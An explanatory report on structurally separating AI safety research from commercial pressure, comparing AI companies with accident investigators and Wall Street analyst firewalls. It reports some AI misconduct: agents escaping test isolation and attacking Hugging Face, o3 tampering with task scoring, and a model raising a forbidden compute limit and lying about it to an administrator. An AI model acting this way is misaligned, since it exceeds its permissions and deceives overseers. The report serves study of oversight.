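# Should AI companies structurally separate safety research from commercial pressure?

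## What would it mean to separate safety research from commercial pressure?

Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on understanding how they could cause serious harm. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because outsiders seldom see a model before its release or learn how its developer trained it. The staff who look for reasons to delay or restrict a product therefore work for executives who want to sell it, and who often set their pay, budgets and deadlines and decide what they may publish. Structural separation means formal arrangements that stop people with commercial goals from controlling the staff who produce or judge safety findings.

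In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under one new vice-president, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). By contrast, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo, in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), had urged companies to give safety teams independence, arguing that they will achieve little without it.

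### Research, evaluation and investigation

Some safety staff develop methods, such as ways to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or tools for reading what goes on inside it. This work probably needs the least separation. Its commercial and safety value often coincide, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also easier to sell. Other researchers can also test a published method themselves. And the staff who develop these methods need the newest models and a lot of computing power, which only the company has. Commercial pressure mostly affects which problems they study and which results they may publish.

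Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often to inform a decision on release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical process in which a company's internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. A bad result at either stage can delay a launch, so the company has a direct stake in the outcome. This strengthens the case for separating those who set the pass mark, and those who judge the result, from people who gain from a pass.

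An incident investigation may implicate the safety team itself, or the executive it answers to. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) found a way to message one another during a test in which OpenAI meant to isolate them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An investigator has to ask who designed the test and who missed the warnings.

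The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, offers a precedent. Congress moved it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974. According to the board's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies, because an accident may expose failings in the department's own rules. A 2017 article in the airline pilots' magazine InterPilot supports this reasoning, reporting that many of the board's investigations lead to more recommendations for the regulator than for anyone else.

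This kind of separation concerns who controls the research, and researchers can still have access to the company's evidence. Independent investigators would learn very little if the company shut them out. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, proposed in July 2026 that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious AI incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

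### How pressure reaches a finding

Commercial pressure can affect safety research through ordinary management decisions, even when no one orders researchers to hide anything. Each kind of decision tends to harm the research in a different way.

| Channel | How it can act | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares | An evaluator who owns company shares loses money if a finding delays a launch | Softened conclusion |
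| Promotion | The manager who owns the product also writes the evaluator's performance review | Question not asked, or softened conclusion |
| Budget and computing power | Executives give scarce chips to the product before the safety tests | Weak test |
| Deadlines | A fixed launch date leaves days for a test that needs weeks | Weak test |
| Choice of questions | Managers decide which risks the team studies | Question not asked |
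| Control of release | The executive who wants the launch decides what counts as a pass | Softened conclusion |
| Control of publication | The company can delay, cut or refuse a text | Result withheld |

Unasked research questions are the hardest distortion to detect because they leave no documents behind. One approach is to look at what companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment before release, while their attention to problems in deployed products, such as bias, declined. This pattern is consistent with commercial pressure, but publication counts can't show whether a company never studied a question or studied it and withheld the results. A research team may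 also have legitimate reasons for changing its subject.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains an example of a weak test. The report rated the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development as very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026), in an external review of that section, objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused these flaws. Haste and inexperience also produce weak tests, which is one reason a single weak test proves little about a company's structure.

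Softening can happen without anyone noticing, including the person doing it. At a medical research workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Sunita Sah of Cornell University described doctors who believe that industry money influences other doctors but not themselves. Sah said that a strong sense of professionalism may guard against deliberate corruption but does nothing against unintended bias, and that it may make people more willing to accept a conflict of interest because they trust themselves to resist it. If the same is true of AI evaluators, hiring people of integrity and telling them to be objective will not be enough, which is the best psychological argument for changing the structure around them.

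Participants at the same workshop heard about a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who found that a generic thyroid drug was equivalent to the branded version, Synthroid. The paper was close to publication when it had to be pulled because the contract gave the industry sponsor final approval. It was eventually published.

### The barriers a company could build

Research analysts at banks advise investors on shares in companies that the bank may also want as clients. American rules deal separately with the different ways this conflict can affect research. The list in the National Law Review (2025) includes review of reports before publication, influence over which companies an analyst covers, supervision, the research budget, pay, information barriers and retaliation. Nearly every item has a counterpart in the table above.

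An information barrier, or firewall, limits communication between two parts of one company. For example, it can stop a banker from pressuring an analyst over a draft. Barriers have a narrower use in AI, because evaluators who cannot talk to the engineers may misunderstand the model they are testing. A workable version would probably restrict particular exchanges, such as product managers' comments on a draft conclusion, but allow technical discussion.

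A reporting line is the chain of managers who direct, assess and can dismiss a person or team. Separating it means that safety staff answer to someone who isn't responsible for shipping products. The usual corporate model is internal audit, a unit that checks whether a company's controls work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as reporting directly to the board. The unit's staff are still company employees, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, do not consider it independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and seven got zero for internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its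 policy says.

Separate pay and budgets remove the subtler forms of commercial pressure. Caputo suggests funding that does not depend on the company's growth, so that staff can oppose the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods. Shares are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in the field own stakes in AI companies, and that former employees of a privately held company may struggle to sell theirs at short notice. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs.

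Removal protection means an employer can dismiss someone only for stated causes or with the consent of a specified body. For example, a US president can remove members of the National Transportation Safety Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Caputo proposes similar protection for safety staff at AI companies, with the company's board ratifying senior appointments. A company could still obstruct a protected evaluator's work by withholding computing power.

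A publication right is an enforceable right to publish findings without the company having to approve the conclusions. The University of California now refuses contracts that let a funder control publication, a policy that would have prevented the Synthroid episode. An AI company has a better reason than a drug maker to review drafts before publication, because describing how a model helps with a biological weapon could itself do harm. The right would therefore have to allow dangerous details to be removed without giving the company a say over the conclusions.

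Outside evaluation leaves the judgement to people the company does not employ, but they can still depend on the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay not to depend on results, but add that an auditor may still feel that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. In the Hugging Face investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates under study and could redact non-public information. The investigators stand by their conclusions and say that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls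 while drafting.

### Independent findings and the power to stop a release

A team can be free to reach and report its own conclusions but have no power over what happens next. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, depends on publishing the facts for its influence. It has no authority to regulate, and recipients may decline its recommendations, according to its slides on the National Academies website.

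Conversely, a board can have the power to stop a release but lack independent information about its risks. Caputo's account of OpenAI in 2024 describes a Preparedness Team that tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. That group decided whether to pass a case upward and what to recommend. Company leadership then chose what to do, subject to a veto by the board of directors. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group, and the board relied on that group and the team beneath it to learn about risks. If the group decided that a risk was not real, the board might never consider using its veto.

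More recent events at OpenAI are harder to interpret. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said its research leads for cyber, biological and other risks all report to its head of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI slowed work on its next model the same month, after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached its own "critical" threshold. OpenAI did not say who made the decision. Outsiders can conclude that someone at the company had the power to slow the work and used it, but they cannot tell whether the people who assessed the model were free to reach a different finding.

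A team that both reports safety findings and can block a launch comes under pressure from everyone who wants the launch, and it may start to soften its findings to avoid a fight it expects to lose. This is an argument for having different people report the findings and decide on the launch, provided that the findings reach the decision-maker unedited.

### How to tell whether a barrier works

A company can put up a barrier and change nothing. To show that one works, a researcher first needs a bias that can be measured. In banking the standard measure is affiliation bias: the extra optimism of analysts whose employer does investment banking for the company they rate, compared with other analysts rating the same company. Call that gap *B*. The researcher then needs to see *B* shrink after the barrier goes up, and to see it shrink by more than it did at firms that built no barrier:

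$$\text{effect} = (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})_{\text{barrier}} - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})_{\text{no barrier}}$$

Suppose that ratings run from one to five, and that the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.2 points at firms with a new barrier and from 0.5 to 0.4 at firms without one. Of the 0.3-point improvement at firms with the barrier, 0.1 would have happened anyway, perhaps because a scandal frightened every firm, so the barrier accounts for the other 0.2. This estimate can still mislead when firms choose whether to build a barrier, because those that volunteer may have been improving already.

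Banks and drug companies are useful comparisons because both tried to separate experts from sales within a profit-making firm, and both left records that researchers could study. The Global Settlement of 2003–2004 required twelve banks to separate research from banking. US regulators have since ended its undertakings, partly because, as Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* notes, a general rule on analysts' conflicts now exists. Drug companies set up medical affairs departments to exchange scientific information with doctors independently of the sales force.

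The comparison is weakest on whether a finding can be checked against later events. An analyst who forecasts a company's earnings learns within months how wrong the forecast was. A claim about a drug can be tested in another trial, though conflicting results still need interpreting. At the National Academies workshop, the cardiologist Rita Redberg described a heart device that had shown no benefit in several papers and then showed a positive result in a trial whose sponsor had helped with the design, the choice of sites and the analysis. Redberg suspects the sponsor's influence, but a better-designed trial could have produced the same results.

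The check barely works for the most important claims about AI, which concern rare disasters. If one evaluator puts the chance of catastrophe from each major release at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 50, a release without a catastrophe is almost equally likely on either estimate. It would take about 156 such releases in a row to favour the lower estimate by twenty to one. At the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, one major release roughly every 110 days, that would take 47 years. A warning that the company heeds is no easier to score, because the fix prevents the outcome that would have proved it right.

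Narrower claims are easier to check. Evidence about what a model can do tends to accumulate after release. METR eventually agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, because later tests supported it and no one had reported that the model had automated a key field, but it still held that Anthropic's own evidence had been inadequate. Records can also show whether a company did what it said. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some of its traffic for eleven months. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered this lapse the most serious item in the company's risk report.

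The nearest AI equivalent of affiliation bias would be the gap between a company's assessment of a model or incident and an outsider's. Such paired assessments have begun to appear. Axios noted in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack came out in the same week as the outside investigators' account. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its report and was involved in editing theirs.

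## Has commercial pressure changed safety work at AI companies?

Commercial pressure has changed safety work in at least one case. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say no extra safeguards followed. This account comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation whose reporters saw messages from the exchange.

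According to Yang Liang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but needs to improve faster. OpenAI's own report on the attack supports the employees on one point, showing that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Better monitoring might or might not have prevented the attack. Still, the executives themselves gave the release date as their reason, which is unusually direct evidence of their motives.

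### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its job was to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, as both leaders left.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20%. They said its computing power came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total arriving in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before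 dissolving it and still have been on schedule.

Several sources agree that there was a shortage of computing power, so that claim is fairly well supported, but whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on terms that it apparently never settled. The shortage alone doesn't show that commercial pressure was to blame, because other research teams also compete for chips and may have received some of the missing computing power.

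Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety strategy and that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to products, as Windows Central recounts. OpenAI disputed this, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026). Leike's account deserves more weight than most departing employees' because he ran the team and knew what it had asked for. But he was also a party to the disagreement, and he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

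A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that even staff could not tell what the company had promised on safety or whether it had delivered. An outside body could check a promise of resources only if the promise specified an amount, a schedule and what counted toward the total.

### Shorter tests before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). For comparison, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. Many outlets repeated the story, all relying on the same eight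 people.

OpenAI's head of safety systems at the time, Johannes Heidecke, said that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing. This answer is reasonable for tests that can be automated. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so days of testing in 2025 may cover as much as weeks did in 2023. Automation helps less with tests that need biologists in a laboratory, or with fine-tuning, in which evaluators train a model further to see what someone determined to misuse it could get from it.

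The criticism is also easiest to check in the case of fine-tuning. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini described how an older model, GPT-4o, could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such results for newer models. OpenAI responded that no standard requires this kind of test, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. In a second dispute, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints (intermediate versions of a model from during training) instead of the finished model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released.

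METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results. METR called this a relatively short time and said it had used only simple software to help the models carry out tasks, according to an excerpt from TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. It expected that the models would have performed better if it had put in more effort.

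An evaluator with too little time is more likely to miss an ability than to imagine one, so hurried tests tend to make a model look safer than it is. Even with only fifteen days, METR caught o3 cheating on roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, which asked the model to make a computation run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. Such a short test can find a problem, but it gives much less support to any claim that no others exist.

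On a page about external testing, OpenAI later described a wider programme for GPT-5, with outside assessments of the model's autonomy, deception, hacking and ability to plan laboratory work. OpenAI says it gave the assessors early checkpoints. The wider range of tests doesn't resolve the complaint about time.

### Which topics companies study

On neglected questions the best evidence is statistical. Strauss and colleagues drew their 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which roughly halved the collection. An OpenAI language model then checked what was left and rejected about two-thirds of it. The model also assigned each remaining paper to one of eight categories, such as alignment, privacy or ethics, from its title and abstract.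 (The paper gives three different names for the model that did this.)

The researchers separately searched all the generative AI papers for keywords related to high-risk uses and behaviours. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of these, compared with 6% of university papers, and no company papers dealt with addiction to AI products or relationships with them. The researchers conclude that companies severely neglect such risks and that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study.

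The topic counts support this less well than the totals suggest. The table shows rates, calculated by dividing the paper's counts by its totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. In all the figures, each institution gets credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
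|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hallucination and other errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |

The widest gaps between university and company publication rates are in medicine and misinformation. Universities have medical schools and social scientists, which may explain much of the difference. If companies were avoiding findings that could hurt them, the widest gaps would probably be in copyright, where they face dozens of lawsuits, and in manipulative behaviour, which involves the design of the product. Companies and universities published at similarly low rates on both topics, although there were so few papers that one or two more would change the result. Companies published at twice the universities'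 rate on hallucination, which is when a model states false things as fact. Customers complain about hallucinations, so the commercial incentive seems to have produced more safety research in this area.

Overall, safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, which also weakens the simple claim that companies neglect this work. The dataset leaves out system cards, which companies publish alongside a model to report many of their tests. The researchers also did not collect papers from Meta's website.

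Researchers' own beliefs can produce the same pattern as commercial pressure. Strauss and colleagues trace some of the shift to a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. A researcher who holds that view will choose to study deception by future models over bias in present ones without pressure from a manager. The steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024 is equally hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons, but they also note that it had moved from pure research towards building Gemini products. A list of the projects that staff proposed and managers turned down would be much better evidence than a count of papers, but only the companies could supply one.

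### Findings that threatened a product or a policy position

An accusation that a company suppressed a finished result is more serious than one that it neglected a topic, and harder for outsiders to verify. Google faced such an accusation in 2020, after managers told Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI, to retract a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its standards. Gebru refused to retract it and lost her job, though she and Google still give different accounts of how. Voss reports that thousands of Google employees and outside researchers protested what they called censorship.

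A similar worry arose about OpenAI's economic research. This is not strictly safety research, but a forecast of heavy job losses could bring regulation that the company does not want. In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two members of the economic research team had left as OpenAI grew more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI responded that the team does rigorous work and studies disruption as well as benefits. Cunningham's message is good evidence that at least one researcher felt pressure, but the broader claim that OpenAI held back unwelcome findings came from unnamed sources.

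The allegations against Meta are more specific. In September 2025, current and former employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed company lawyers discouraging and shaping research into harm to children in Meta's virtual reality products. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, repeated the allegations under oath in the Senate. Meta said that its accusers had combined a few examples into a false story, and that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people. That number is weak evidence against the allegations, because a company can approve many studies and still have its lawyers remove the most damaging question from each.

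Meta had a strong financial reason to worry about such questions. Voss reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion with 51 attorneys general, who alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively. The settlement requires no admission of wrongdoing and proves nothing about suppressed research. But it shows how useful internal findings can be to the other side in a lawsuit, which gives a cautious lawyer a motive to stop a study before it starts.

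### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's case concerns how a company acts on its safety findings. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, the company had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Voss reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine the reasons were competitive pressure and the need for enough flexibility to remain viable.

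In this case, the company itself said that competition influenced its decision. That does not settle whether the decision made the world less safe. If a careful developer pauses alone while others continue, the most dangerous models may arrive at about the same time, and the careful developer will have less say over how the industry handles them. This argument could be correct, but it is also convenient for the company, and the people judging it stood to lose from a pause.

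Anthropic has accepted some commercial losses. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A judge ruled the designation unlawful in August. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company may still slow down or hold back, even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

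Separating Anthropic's evaluators from its sales staff would not have preserved the pledge, because the pressure came from rival companies and fell on the executives who decide what to do after evaluators report. Structural separation can protect evaluators' reports, but a promise to act on them needs other support, such as a law or an agreement that binds competitors too.

### Why complaints cannot show how common the problem is

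The number of public complaints depends on how many people see a problem and how many of them speak out. Suppose two companies each have 500 safety staff. At the first, 5% have seen commercial pressure distort their work and 40% of those speak out, which produces 10 complaints. At the second, 20% have seen it but only 2% of those speak out, which produces 2 complaints, even though four times as many of its staff have seen the problem.

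Employees' willingness to talk varies for reasons that have little to do with safety. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that accused the companies of using non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to suppress dissent. Dismissals can also make the remaining staff more cautious, whatever the employer's reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, which involved people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI appears in more of these cases than any other company, which may be because it has the worst problem, the staff most willing to talk, or the most attention from reporters.

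Resignations are also limited as evidence because people who leave over safety differ from those who stay. Some who stay may have seen the same events and judged them acceptable, and others may not want to lose their shares. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills in November 2026, which is a lot of sources for a news story. But some of them described a fear that executives will choose profit over safety, which is a prediction. An anonymous survey of all safety staff at several companies, run by an outside body that also published the response rate, would come closer to measuring how often executives have made that choice.

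### When companies publish bad news

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, issued with the models in April 2025, reports that o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions about people and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for o3's predecessor, o1. The card also describes cheating that METR discovered and an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo gave a model a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and then told an administrator that it had kept to the original.

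OpenAI's disclosures are evidence against the idea that it suppresses everything awkward, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the company could have gained by staying silent. Anyone could have measured o3's false answers after its release, so hiding them would have delayed their discovery by a few weeks at most. The warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack were much harder for outsiders to discover, so admitting to them is stronger evidence of its candour, though independent investigators were publishing their own account that same week.

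Safety findings have also delayed products. Voss's article opens with an example, despite a title saying that such findings keep losing to product timelines. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down over the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, and some business customers lost access in the middle of their work. In September, the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

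OpenAI gave something up with each of these decisions. But they came after its agents had publicly attacked another company, and OpenAI announced the September delay the day before technology executives were due to meet the president about AI risks. By then, another accident might have hurt the company more than a late release. A harder test would be a danger that only OpenAI's staff knew about, at a time when nobody outside the company was watching.

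## Did walling off Wall Street's analysts make their advice less biased?

Walling off analysts mostly worked at the twelve banks that had to do it. Within a few years of the Global Settlement, their analysts had almost stopped favouring the banks' own clients, while analysts at other large banks, under looser rules, showed much the same bias as before. But regulators had also fined and publicly disgraced the twelve banks, so some of the improvement may have come from fear of a second scandal.

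### How the conflict worked

Research analysts at a bank give companies' shares ratings such as "buy", "hold" or "sell". The trading commissions and other fees that investors paid for this research did not cover its cost. In 2002 Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, explained that the analysts were heavily subsidised by investment banking, which is the business of raising money for companies by selling their shares and bonds, and advising them on mergers. Companies were reluctant to give that work to a bank whose analyst did not praise their shares. Buy ratings generally outnumbered sell ratings by 50 to one.

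In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, released internal emails in which Merrill Lynch's internet analysts, led by Henry Blodget, derided shares they were urging investors to buy. The following month the bank agreed to pay $100 million. A year later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accused Merrill of publishing reports on five internet companies that contradicted its analysts' private views, and reports on two others that broke antifraud law (NYU case database, 2025). Similar accusations against other banks led to the Global Settlement, which totaled $1.5 billion (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*).

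The emails showed that some analysts knew their advice was bad, but the wider pattern did not depend on such cynicism. In *Analysts' Advice on IPOs and Regulations*, Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2023) studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Before regulators stepped in, analysts whose own bank had managed the sale gave more optimistic ratings than other analysts did, in both the United States and the European Union.

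Analysts' flattering recommendations may not have helped their banks win business. In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm studied 16,625 American share and debt offerings between December 1993 and June 2002, and found no evidence that aggressive recommendations or upgrades made a bank more likely to be chosen. If every bank competing for a deal flatters the client, flattery gives none of them an advantage, though a bank that stopped might still lose out. Or bankers may have been wrong about what clients reward. Either way, managers can pressure experts for a commercial benefit that never arrives.

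### What the twelve banks had to do

The barriers are in the SEC's *Addendum A*, a list of undertakings attached to each bank's court judgment. The details below come from the version Deutsche Bank accepted in 2004.

Analysts could no longer report to bankers, directly or indirectly. The head of research could share a boss with the head of investment banking, but only if that boss had no direct responsibility for banking. Research and banking could therefore still answer to the same senior executive, who cared about the profits of both.

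Senior managers from outside investment banking set the research budget. They could consider the firm's total revenue but not its revenue from investment banking. Each year, a committee of directors, or a similar group without management duties, checked that they had followed this rule.

The same managers and the head of research decided analysts' pay together. Bankers had no say in it and could not contribute to performance reviews. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay also had to depend on measurable quality and accuracy, such as how the analyst's forecasts compared with those of other firms. This rule gave lead analysts an incentive to be right, in addition to removing a bad one. AI companies would find it hard to apply the same rule to forecasts of rare disasters, which take too long to score.

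Bankers also lost their influence over which companies analysts covered. A bank that stopped covering a company had to publish a final report explaining why. This is one of the few rules that address research that isn't done. An equivalent rule for AI would require a company to announce when it stopped testing for a particular risk and explain why.

The firewall between the departments banned all communication about business, apart from a list of exceptions. A banker who wanted an analyst's view of a proposed deal had to go through research managers or have a lawyer or compliance officer in the room, an arrangement the industry calls chaperoning. When a bank's internal committee was considering a deal, the analyst could speak to it with the bankers present but also had to be given a chance to speak without them. That last rule would suit an AI company well. Evaluators could discuss a model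 freely with its engineers and still have time alone with whoever decides on its release.

Analysts could not take part in pitches, the meetings where a bank tries to win a client's business, or communicate with companies in any other way for that purpose. They also could not join road shows, the promotional tours companies hold before selling shares.

Each bank had to warn on the first page of every research report that it did business, or wanted to, with the companies it covered. Each quarter it also had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts under their names, so investors could check each analyst's record. Paul Irvine, a finance professor at Emory University, had called for something similar after Merrill's earlier deal, comparing it to a batting average.

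For five years, each bank also had to buy research from at least three independent providers and give it free to its American customers. When a customer bought shares, the written confirmation generally had to show the independent rating as well as the bank's own.

Finally, an outside monitor reviewed whether the barriers worked. The bank paid the monitor but could not dismiss them without written approval from the SEC's staff, and the monitor could not work for the bank in any other role for three years afterwards. If the bank and the monitor could not agree on a recommendation, the SEC's staff decided. But the monitor carried out only one review, in 2005, and in 2008 the bank certified its own compliance.

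A separate set of rules applied to the whole industry. In May 2002 the SEC approved restrictions written by the two bodies that then policed brokers, the National Association of Securities Dealers and the New York Stock Exchange, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*. These rules stopped bankers from supervising analysts, vetoing their reports or paying them for particular deals. Brokers also had to disclose what share of their ratings were buys, holds and sells. Other measures required analysts to certify that they believed what they wrote. The settlement's fines, chaperones, monitor and free independent research applied only to its twelve banks, so researchers could compare those banks with the rest of the industry.

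### How to calculate the bias

Suppose five analysts rate the same company on a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy). Their ratings are 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3, so the median is 4. The analyst who gave it a 5 works for a bank that recently sold the company's bonds, so that analyst is affiliated. The affiliated analyst's relative rating is 5 − 4 = +1.

Then the market crashes and every analyst cuts their rating by one point, to 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The median is now 3, so the affiliated analyst's relative rating is still +1. Anyone who looked only at the average rating would see much less optimism, but the favouritism has not changed.

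One rating proves nothing, since the affiliated analyst may sincerely like the company. Researchers therefore average relative ratings over many companies before they work out the affiliation bias. These invented figures show the whole calculation:

| Banks and period | Affiliated analysts | Unaffiliated analysts | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement banks, before | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Settlement banks, after | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
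| Other banks, before | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Other banks, after | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Bias fell by 0.26 points (81%) at the settlement banks and by 0.04 points at the others, so the estimated effect of the settlement is 0.22 points. This estimate depends on the two groups of banks being comparable, and they were not entirely alike.

### What happened to the ratings

Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, made this comparison using real ratings from 1998 to 2009. They counted an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's bank had sold shares or debt for the company or advised it on a merger. Earlier researchers had mostly counted only share sales, so they missed some relationships that could bias a rating.

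Before the settlement, both groups of banks showed strong bias. Afterwards, it fell by as much as 81% at the twelve settlement banks, according to Larocque's summary of the study for Harvard Law School's forum on corporate governance. That was the largest fall the researchers found, so it's better treated as an upper limit than as a typical result. At the other banks, affiliated analysts kept giving more positive and fewer negative ratings than their unaffiliated peers. Corwin and colleagues concluded that the industry-wide rules had been "largely ineffective" at large banks outside the settlement.

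The researchers also compared analysts employed before the settlement with those who arrived later. At the settlement banks, the remaining bias seemed to come from the earlier group. The newcomers showed none, and by the end of the period the bias had disappeared. At the other banks, both groups were biased throughout.

This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a barrier. Analysts who had learned the job under the old system partly kept its habits, or perhaps their friendships with clients. If the new rules had been enough by themselves, everyone's ratings should have changed at about the same time. Larocque suggests that hiring, training or culture changed. An AI company that walled off its current safety team might likewise have to wait some years, and replace some staff, before seeing the full effect.

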